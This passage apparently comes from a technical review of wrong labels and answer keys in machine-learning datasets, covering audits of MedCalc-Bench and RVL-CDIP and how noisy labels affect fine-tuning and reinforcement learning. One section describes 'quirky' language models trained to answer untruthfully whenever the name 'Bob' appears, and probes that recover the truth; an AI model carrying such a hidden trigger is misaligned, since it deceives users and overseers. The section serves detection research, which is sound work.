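The physicians' cases are the best evidence because their answers did not come from either labelling pipeline. Both copies started at 28% on these cases. The original labels matched the physicians' answers 20% of the time, so a model that had learned to reproduce the original pipeline perfectly would have scored 20%. The copy trained on the original labels improved to 38.4%, so it evidently learned something useful from the correct labels and did not reproduce every error.

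Part of the 13.5-point gap may come from unanswerable questions. The original labels are always a number or a date, so the copy trained on them never earned the answer reward for writing "unknown". The copy trained on the new labels sometimes did, because about 6% of the new training labels are "unknown". Unanswerable questions are probably over-represented among the 50 cases, because the selection treated "unknown" as the largest disagreement. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from learning to abstain and how much from learning to calculate correctly.

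The gap is smaller on the 887 examples, where the two sets of labels mostly agree. This test favours the copy trained on the new labels, because the same pipeline produced both its training labels and the test labels. If Gemini misread a scoring rule, a model that learned the misreading would gain points for it. The gains on the last three tests were about one or two points, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.4 points with a different sampling setting. The new labels at least did not make the model worse at other medical questions.

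Ye and colleagues give an interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the gap on the physicians' cases. This seems to reflect variation between versions of the model saved late in training, all tested on the same 50 patients. The gap amounts to about seven cases, and a different 50 patients could give a noticeably different result. But the new labels also did better in all nine combinations of training settings they tried. They tested only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently to wrong labels.

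### What later versions corrected

The audit and the training experiment used the original MedCalc-Bench (v1.0). Its makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and MedCalc-Bench Verified in December. According to the release notes, they repaired calculators and replaced badly matched notes, but Ye and colleagues could not tell how the labels in the Verified version were checked. They estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test examples and annotations.

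In their own tests, scores rose sharply between v1.0 and v1.2 of MedCalc-Bench, from 62.6% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 50.7% to 65.3% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Better labels probably explain much of the gain, but some of it could come from the many new examples being easier. In January 2026, Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores of 54.4% and 47.9% for these models without naming the version, which makes the scores hard to interpret. They are much closer to the v1.0 results, so Anthropic probably used the old labels.

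Errors also remained in the Verified version. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on that version's 1,100 test questions with the relevant formula in the prompt. The model missed 198, and the stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of those. Of the 58 that both models missed, 19 had a faulty label or scoring rule, 29 were probably model mistakes, and 10 were too ambiguous to decide.

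One fault caused ten of the 19. The script for APACHE-II, which measures how ill an intensive-care patient is, looked up a field under the wrong name and so left out the points for chronic ill health. Each calculator has 20 questions, so the mismatch affected at least half of the APACHE-II questions.

The 19 faulty questions make up 1.7% of the test set, but there are probably more. The review covered only questions that both models had missed, and it used corrected versions of some calculators, which would have removed other errors from the count.

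### Groups of models on general language data

The MedCalc-Bench audit flagged more labels than physicians could check. Nahum and colleagues used a sample small enough for experts to check every disagreement, with 160 random examples from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four language models, including GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, labelled each example with four different prompts. Averaging the models' probabilities gave a predicted label and a measure of confidence.

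Two of the authors then judged every example on which the prediction differed from the original label. They saw neither label, worked independently and discussed any differences afterwards. The table shows how often the models disagreed with the dataset and how often the dataset was wrong:

| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed | Original label wrong | Share of disagreements with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
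| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, the experts upheld the original label in slightly more than half of the disagreements, so an auditor who trusted the models would have reported about twice as many errors as there were. High-confidence flags were more reliable. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

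Because the examples were a random sample, their error rates can be used to estimate the rate in each whole dataset, unlike results from the 50 MedCalc-Bench cases. Allowing for sampling error, Nahum and colleagues estimate that at least 3.0% of the labels in PAWS and 15.8% of those in BEGIN are wrong. These estimates could still be too low, because they counted a label as correct whenever it matched the models' label.

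For training data, Nahum and colleagues also tried removing or reversing the flagged labels without expert review, which improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. They could reverse labels because each label had only two possible values. A clinical calculation has many possible answers, so knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal the right one.

### A second reviewer who defends the answer key

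If many models choose the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the models may share a mistake or the key may be wrong. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical exam and research questions. All 12 disagreed with the key on 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asked whether a particular disability score alone adequately measures how stroke patients are doing. The key's answer is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no".

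To see which explanation was more common, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys of 612 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was not one of the 12 models. The questions included the 107 that all 12 models had missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all 12 had answered correctly. The auditor did not know which group a question belonged to or how other models had answered. It could see the key but had to choose its own answer before judging the key.

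A second reviewer then re-examined every flag with instructions to defend the published key. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The first pass produced 136 flags, of which 125 stood:

| Questions | Number | First flags | Flags that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
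| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All 12 models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flags in the audit were for answer keys judged wrong or outdated. The other 100 were for questions with a second good answer, missing information or some other flaw, and replacing the key would not fix most of them.

The audit rejected the key for 59 of the 94 questions on which at least eight models had agreed against it. Agreement between models was therefore a good reason to re-examine a key. But the audit did not reject the key for the other 35 questions, more than a third, and the models may well have shared a mistake on those.

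The second reviewer protects against auditors that flag questions too readily. It saw only the flagged questions, so it could not catch errors that the first pass missed. It also added no independent expertise, because the whole audit relied on language models, which may have learned the same misconceptions as the models being tested. No clinician has adjudicated the flags, which Nananukul and Kejriwal released for clinicians to review.

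The audit flagged 125 questions, which is 20% of those it covered but only 4% of all 3,076. It flagged none of the 60 questions sampled from the 1,448 that every model had answered correctly, but with a sample of that size, the error rate among the 1,448 could still be as high as about 5%, or roughly 70 faulty keys. The audit left out another 1,076 questions, on which the best models agreed but some weaker ones failed.

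## Testing what supervised fine-tuning took from wrong labels

Once an audit has produced corrected labels, the auditor can check whether a model trained on the old ones learned their errors. Whether the wrong labels were consistent with each other often matters more than how many there were, because supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy loss.

### Why the most common label wins

Take a group of inputs that a model treats alike, because it has found no useful difference between them. Let f_k be the share of the group with the label k, and p_k the probability that the model gives to k. The average loss on the group is

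$$-\sum_k f_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k f_k \log f_k \;+\; \sum_k f_k \log\frac{f_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is never negative and is zero only when every p_k equals f_k. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the label frequencies, whether or not the labels are correct.

Consider again the two datasets of 1,000 examples, each with ten kinds of question and 10% wrong labels. Every question has its own answer, so the frequencies here are those of ways of answering, such as using the right formula or a particular wrong one. A model that matched them exactly would end up like this:

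| Dataset and kind of question | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, all ten kinds | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Faulty template, the kind it produced | 0 | 1.00 |
| Faulty template, the other nine kinds | 1.00 | 0 |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it scores 100% after training on the scattered errors but 90% after training on the faulty template, with every mistake on the same kind of question.

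Scattered errors can be very common before they change the most probable answer. If there are K options and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label remains the most common until (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten options. Chong and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which neural networks performed well with 100 random labels for every original one. If all the wrong labels are the same, the right label stops being the most common at 50%.

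RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned documents, contains a natural example. Some of its pages contain only a notice that an image is not available online, so none of the 16 categories fits them. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, of which 375 (76%) are labeled "advertisement". According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, even the 11 that had other labels.

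Models differ in which inputs they treat alike, and this affects how exactly they can learn a label error. Suppose that a template is used for 100 men and 100 women and is wrong only for the men. If a model treats men and women alike, half of its training answers for this combined group are right and half are wrong. A model that distinguishes them can learn the error more exactly, giving the right answer for every woman and the wrong one for every man.

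### What longer training changes

Fine-tuning rarely reaches the minimum of the loss, so the order in which models learn also matters. They tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) cites a study of BERT that described three phases, in which the model fits the general pattern, settles, and then memorises individual examples.

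In the last phase, the model distinguishes inputs that it used to treat alike. In the extreme case, each training example forms its own group, with its recorded label as the only one. Longer training can therefore make a model memorise scattered errors that it ignored at first, and stopping early can prevent this.

Stopping training early probably does little against a faulty template, because the faulty rule is a pattern shared across examples. In the *NoiseBench* experiments, models' predictions matched real annotation errors from the start of training. Li and Sen cite evidence that methods that update only a few parameters resist label noise better than full fine-tuning because they have less capacity to memorise. These methods may still learn a faulty template, since a simple wrong rule takes little capacity to learn.

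### Scattered and consistent errors at the same rate

Khan and Misri compared the two kinds of error in November 2026. They fine-tuned Laya, an encoder that reads a message and picks one of several named options, on 2,818 examples. In some runs, they replaced a share of the labels with other options chosen at random. In another, they replaced about 20% with the wrong option that models trained on clean data rated most plausible. They tested every model on 1,065 examples whose labels they had not changed. They also trained a much simpler classifier based only on which words and letter sequences occur.

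| Share and type of wrong training labels | Change in Laya's accuracy (points) | Change for the simpler classifier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random option | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random option | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, random option | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, most confusable option | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, most confusable option | Not run | −35.1 |

With clean labels, Laya scored 86.9%. Errors towards the confusable option lowered the score more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate, and almost as much as random errors at twice the rate.

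The frequency argument alone gives no reason to expect a loss at 20%, since four out of five labels in each class are still right. The loss probably comes from messages that were already hard to classify. Suppose a model trained on clean labels would give 55% to the right option, A, and 45% to B. If a fifth of A's labels change to B and a fifth of B's change to a third option, A falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and B rises to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.47, overtaking A. If the same share of errors were spread evenly over eleven other options, A would stay ahead, at about 0.45 to 0.37.

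Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting of Laya only once, and a language model wrote all the data. The wrong labels in a class agreed with each other and also named an especially plausible option. A run that sent every error to a fixed but implausible option would have separated these two effects. They also used the test examples to pick the confusable options, which may slightly exaggerate the difference. The simpler classifier still gives the ranking some support, because its results with noisy labels are averages of three runs.

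Label noise also lowered Laya's confidence. After clean training, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. It was 12.3 points below with 20% random errors and 7.2 points below with 20% confusable errors. A model that follows label frequencies should show this pattern, although the software also adjusted the confidence scale on examples with the same errors. Unusually low confidence may therefore indicate conflicting labels, but it would not reveal a template that is wrong every time.

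Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, made a similar comparison with medical images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical figures and captions, labelled 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as showing cancer or not, and about 27% of its labels were wrong. Image classifiers trained mainly on these labels reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. When the researchers instead flipped the same share of correct labels at random, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96. For skin images, the AUC was also lower with consistent errors than with random ones, by 0.08 to 0.20.

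Chest X-rays showed the opposite result: BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.04 higher than randomly flipped labels did. Most of the 15 labels in this dataset are rare. If 1% of patients have a finding, flipping 28% of the labels leaves about 0.7 true positives and 28 false ones per 100 patients. BiomedCLIP only classified each X-ray as normal or abnormal, and that result served as the label for every finding, but it still carried some information about most of them. So knowing the error rate and that the errors are consistent isn't enough to determine how much harm they do.

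### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

Li and Sen fine-tuned three language models on data with 20%, 30% or 40% wrong labels and tested them on clean data. To create the wrong labels, they swapped the positive and negative labels on reviews, replaced answers to questions about a passage with answers from other examples, and replaced French translations of English sentences with unrelated French sentences.

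| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, accuracy | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, accuracy | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, F1 | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, F1 | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
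| Translation, BLEU | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

(BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.)

The review and translation results fit the frequency argument fairly well. A review has only one possible wrong label, so the wrong labels are consistent, and accuracy dropped sharply for two of the models as the error rate approached 50%. The unrelated French sentences had nothing in common, and both models in the table lost less than 2.5 points. The question-answering results fit less well, because the substituted answers were also random, yet the losses were large.

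Individual results warrant caution because Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with clean ones, and better on questions with 40% than with 30%. All the errors were random, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a wrong rule that applies only to certain inputs.

Li and Sen also added spelling and grammar mistakes to the inputs, which usually made little difference. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the answers before correcting the wording of the inputs.

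### Replies with some useful content

When only part of a written reply is wrong, the model still trains on a lot of correct text.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had larger models write step-by-step solutions to maths problems, then separated the solutions with right final answers from those with wrong ones. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, did better after training on the wrong-answer solutions than after training on correct solutions written by people. Its best accuracy on the MATH test after training on model-written solutions was 23%, compared with 17% after training on human-written ones.

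Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that text from another language model is closer to what the small model would write itself, so it is easier to learn from. The second is that many wrong solutions contain valid steps. Paraphrasing the human solutions with a language model also improved results, which supports the first reason. The comparison with human solutions therefore mixes the effects of correctness and style.

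The comparison is fairer in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because one model wrote both the right and the wrong solutions. Gemma-2-2B solved almost none of the puzzles before training, 16% after training on wrong solutions and 36% after training on right ones. The wrong solutions therefore taught it something, but much less than the right ones did.

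Chandra and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil all the later steps. If a template gets the same step wrong in every reply, the correct text around that step probably won't stop the model from learning the error.

### Counting how often the old label returns

Overall accuracy can't show whether a model learned a particular error. A more direct test looks only at examples whose labels have changed:

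1. Collect examples outside the training set whose old label was wrong and whose corrected label rests on independent evidence. Relabelling projects are a good source, such as those for SemCor, a corpus whose words are labelled with dictionary senses.
2. Give the model each input without either label.
3. Count how often it returns the old label, the corrected one or something else.
4. Do the same with a model that never trained on the old labels.

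The last step is necessary because some wrong labels are mistakes a model might make without being taught to, such as confusing a memo with a letter.

RVL-CDIP suits this test because its reviewers checked every label. They found about 10.5% wrong: 5.2% of the pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Only pages with a single corrected category are usable, which leaves 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages.

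LayoutLMv3, a model that uses the text, layout and image of a page, predicted the original label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies predicted the original label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%. LayoutLMv3 reproduced more of the errors and also scored higher on the usual measure, accuracy on the original test labels (94.8% against 88.9%).

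*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* doesn't give these counts for models that never trained on the dataset, but one can estimate from their accuracy how often they chose the corrected label. SigLIP, a general model for matching images with text, correctly classified 61.4% of the 35,280 pages with undisputed labels, or about 21,660. With the 1,166 relabelled pages added, it correctly classified 61.3% of 36,446, or about 22,340. So it must have given the corrected label for roughly 680 of the 1,166, or about 58%. The same calculation for LayoutLMv3 gives 16%, close to the reported figure.

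| Model | Trained on the original labels | Accuracy on the original test labels | Corrected label on the 1,166 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | Yes | 94.8% | 15.7% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Yes | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| SigLIP | No | 56.2% | About 58% |
| Jev 1.13, reading the page image | No | 72.1% | About 63% |

Rounding in the published scores could move the last two estimates by about three points. Even so, models that scored much worse on the benchmark chose the corrected label far more often, so most of LayoutLMv3's errors on these pages are not ones that every model would make.

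The original labels came from a litigation archive, not from expert annotators, and the archive never defined its categories. The reviewers based their definitions on how the archive had most often used each category. For example, they assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques were more common there than under "invoice". Some of the 1,166 "errors" are therefore departures from a convention the reviewers chose. The test still measures whether a model follows the old labels, but for such pages it doesn't show that the model is wrong about the document.

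The audit also found one way that models reproduce labels the page itself doesn't support. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on about 92% of the documents, and documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category. A classifier given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time. The researchers then erased the codes from the test pages and measured the accuracy of four text-reading neural models against the original labels. Accuracy fell by 7.8 to 8.6 points on pages where no single category was clearly right, and by at most 1.4 points on all other pages. Errors that look random from a page's text may therefore be predictable from a stamp in its corner, so the test is worth repeating with such marks removed.

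If the auditor knows the faulty rule, new examples test for it better than old ones. For the kidney equation with the wrong coefficient for men, the auditor could write notes for new male patients and calculate both the right answer and the faulty script's answer. A model that returns the script's answer for patients who were not in its training data has learned the faulty rule. Notes about women, for whom the script was correct, would show whether the model's error is confined to men.

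### Test sets that share the errors

LayoutLMv3 reproduced about 884 of the 1,166 wrong labels in the original RVL-CDIP test set. These answers were scored as correct and contributed 2.2 points to its accuracy of 94.8%. Its answers matched the corrected labels on only about 183 of the 1,166 pages.

Chong and colleagues showed how this can mislead someone who looks only at the test score. They trained a model to identify parts of speech in tweets, replacing up to 20% of the labels with mistakes people had actually made. As they added more of the more challenging types of mistake to both the training and test labels, accuracy measured against those flawed test labels appeared to rise. Accuracy on clean test labels fell steadily. With random errors, accuracy on clean labels stayed high even at high error rates.

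Testing on documents from other sources can reveal effects of wrong labels that a test set from the same source as the training data misses. The RVL-CDIP researchers collected 1,002 mostly recent documents in the same categories and retrained their models on corrected labels. LayoutLMv3 gained 2.7 points on the RVL-CDIP test set but 13.4 points on the new documents, from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of the gain on the new documents came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of the handwritten pages, and models trained on the corrected labels recognised 93%. Part of the improvement may come from removing pages rather than relabelling them, since the corrected training set was about 23,000 pages smaller.

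### When students exceed their supervisors

Some models outperform the source of their labels rather than simply imitating it. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on labels from a much weaker one. The strong model outperformed the weaker one, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

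*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains this through complementary knowledge. A student model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% when trained on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy, if each model is right on some examples that the other gets wrong. The labels show the student what the task is, and its own knowledge can correct some of the supervisor's mistakes.

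Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied simple mathematical models and found three ways for a student to do better:

- It can make up for a supervisor that fitted its own training data too closely.
- Its training can favour solutions that resemble the truth more than the supervisor's do.
- It can learn easy features of the task from the supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for harder ones.

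Other researchers point to early stopping, which ends training before the student has absorbed all of the supervisor's errors.

None of this means that the student drops a consistent error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate which errors a student inherits in a simplified setting. Let f be the true answers and e the supervisor's errors. The operator P keeps the part of a pattern that the student is able to represent, and Q keeps the rest. The average squared errors are

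$$\text{supervisor} = \lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert Qe\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student} = \lVert Qf\rVert^2 + \lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

The student inherits every supervisor error it can represent and filters out the others. It also adds errors where the truth is too complex for it to represent. Suppose that the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the student can represent the truth completely. The student's error is 4 if 4 of the 5 come from patterns it can represent, and 1 if only 1 does. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different accuracy.

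A wrong coefficient for all men is a simple pattern, so a capable model can represent it easily. Greater capacity helps the student represent the truth, but it also lets the student learn more of the supervisor's errors. LayoutLMv3 and the word-frequency classifier differed in this way. However, the mathematics covers only linear learners and doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning a whole language model, whose earlier knowledge may make it less likely to learn a wrong label.

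A student model with little relevant pretraining can perform about as well as the model that labelled its data. Xu and colleagues trained six image models, the largest with 11 times as many parameters as the smallest, mainly on BiomedCLIP's labels for images of lymph-node tissue. BiomedCLIP had an AUC of about 0.84, and the six students scored between 0.841 and 0.865. Five had been pretrained on everyday photographs and the sixth had no pretraining, so they probably had no prior information about tumours that could have corrected BiomedCLIP's errors.

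A student model that beats its supervisor overall may still have copied a particular error. The model that learned from the CheXpert rules corrected unusual forms of negation but still missed a phrase that the rules always missed. Auditors should count the old labels separately for each known fault, because an average over all faults can hide one that the model learned completely.

### Whether the right answer is still inside the model

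A model that gives a wrong answer may still contain information about the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Without the name, the models answered truthfully.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiments on another type of network, explains that the probes were trained only on prompts without "Bob" and then had to find the right answer in prompts that contained it.

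The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful prompts. For example, if the AUC were 0.90 without "Bob" and 0.30 with it, the probe would raise the lower figure to about 0.83. It recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those it was trained on. Probes worked especially well in the middle layers of the network. A separate method, which looks for unusual internal activity, detected untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95. Researchers still use quirky models to test such methods, as in *MechELK* (2026).

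Training rewarded the quirky model for right answers to prompts without "Bob", so it favored keeping the ability to produce them. But if a faulty template makes every example of a certain calculation wrong, nothing in the fine-tuning data rewards the model for keeping the correct method. How much of the method remains depends on how well the model had learned it before fine-tuning and how much fine-tuning changed the model.

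Li and Sen's measurements suggest that some information is lost. They trained probes on each layer of their review classifiers. The models trained on reversed labels differed most from the clean ones in the layers that carry the most information about the task, while the early layers changed little. Even when these models gave the same answer as before, their internal representation of the input had shifted, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the wrong labels had no effect.

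An auditor can start with two easier checks. The first is to ask the original model, before fine-tuning, the same questions. If it never knew the answers, there is nothing to recover. The second is to ask the fine-tuned model the questions without using the template's wording. Correct answers would mean that the error is tied to that wording and that the model still has the right method.

If both models fail these checks, a probe may still help. The auditor should train it on kinds of question whose labels experts have confirmed and then apply it to the faulty kind, because a probe trained on the faulty labels would learn to predict the error. Even the best probes recovered only part of the gap in models built for this experiment, so an expert should check any answer the probe gives before using it as a label.

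## Training by reinforcement when the answer key is wrong

In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong label affects a model even if the model would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stored answer, or key, only determines which of the model's own answers earn a reward, so a wrong key mainly reinforces mistakes the model already makes some of the time.

### From a stored answer to an update

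GRPO, the method behind Ye and colleagues' MedCalc-Bench training experiment, turns a key into an update in three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 16, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if not.
2. The software computes each answer's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

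3. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a probability.

Suppose the key is wrong and four of the 16 answers match it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The four matching answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the other 12 get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If six of those 12 are correct, they get the same −0.58 as the six that are wrong in some other way, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

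If no answer matches the key, every reward equals the mean of 0. All the advantages are then 0 and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all 16 match:

| Answers that match the key | Advantage of a matching answer | Advantage of any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None match | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | None left |

When the answer key is wrong, training strongly reinforces a single answer that happens to match it. Once the wrong answer has become common, training strongly penalizes the few remaining correct answers.

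*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. The wrong answers from the faulty kidney equation in MedCalc-Bench would probably be active for many models, because the equation uses the women's coefficient for men. A model that sometimes confuses the two coefficients would match the key when it did so, and training would reward that mistake for every male patient in the data.

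Inactive keys still waste examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 maths problems after replacing some of the keys with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Training raised its average score on six maths tests from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the keys were inactive, but only to 36.1% when half were.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

In 2025, several researchers reported that models could learn almost as well from bad rewards as from good ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known results in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

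| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of the answers) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues got the wrong answers from the model itself, by taking its most common answer to each training problem and keeping only the problems on which that answer was wrong.

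Llama and OLMo models gained little from these rewards or got worse, so Qwen's gains probably depend on what it learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and these solutions were right far more often than the others. Code became more common under all the bad rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without any reinforcement training, raised its score to 64.4%. A reward can therefore improve a test score by encouraging a useful habit, even if it carries no information about the right answers.

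Shao and colleagues suggest that training on wrong keys produced gains because many of the keys were close to the truth, and because the model must finish with a readable answer to match any key. They attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already common. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

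In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

#### Right answers among the wrong ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the software didn't recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to look for matches. They removed 16.4% of the "wrong" answers, leaving 12,769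 problems.

Some right answers may remain, since eight out of 20 would suggest a rate of at least 22%. But Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in the last 100 GPT-5 judgements they inspected.

After this cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong answers than on right ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American maths competitions. Training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. It also made the model less likely than before training to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

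In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 between right and wrong keys was 5.0 points. The gaps in the two papers differ by four points, though this may partly reflect differences in training set-up. Right keys worked better in both papers, and the results differ mainly in how much better.

Zhu and Kang also explain that these wrong keys were so easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes, so many of its answers matched them from the start. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. The model also became more certain of its answers sooner and explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". A high reward early in training is therefore no evidence that the keys are correct.

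Random keys did much more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. A likely reason is that most groups contained no match and gave no training signal, so the few accidental matches dominated the updates, each rewarding a guess with a large advantage. Random keys differ from Shao and colleagues' random rewards, which did not favour any particular answer.

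#### Replies and remaining disagreements

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) use programming tasks to argue for a more tolerant view of verifier errors. They reversed the test results for whole groups of answers, chosen at random. Qwen3 8B finished within one point of the score it reached without reversals when 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points when 30% were. The interval for the 20% result includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score by about four points.

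These results do not contradict Zhu and Kang's. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, whereas a wrong key is wrong every time, and they point out that their experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the apparent conflict in the same way, by separating random reversals from wrong keys that follow the model's own errors.

Researchers still disagree about why bad rewards help Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to leaked test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a test without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers, which it traces to particular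 layers of the model. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on other models and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

### Human errors in database queries

All the errors so far were artificial. Zhu and Kang tested natural errors using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Each answer key is a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the model earns a reward if its own query returns the same result. In a random sample of 600 training examples, one researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they changed 372 (62%).

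They then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

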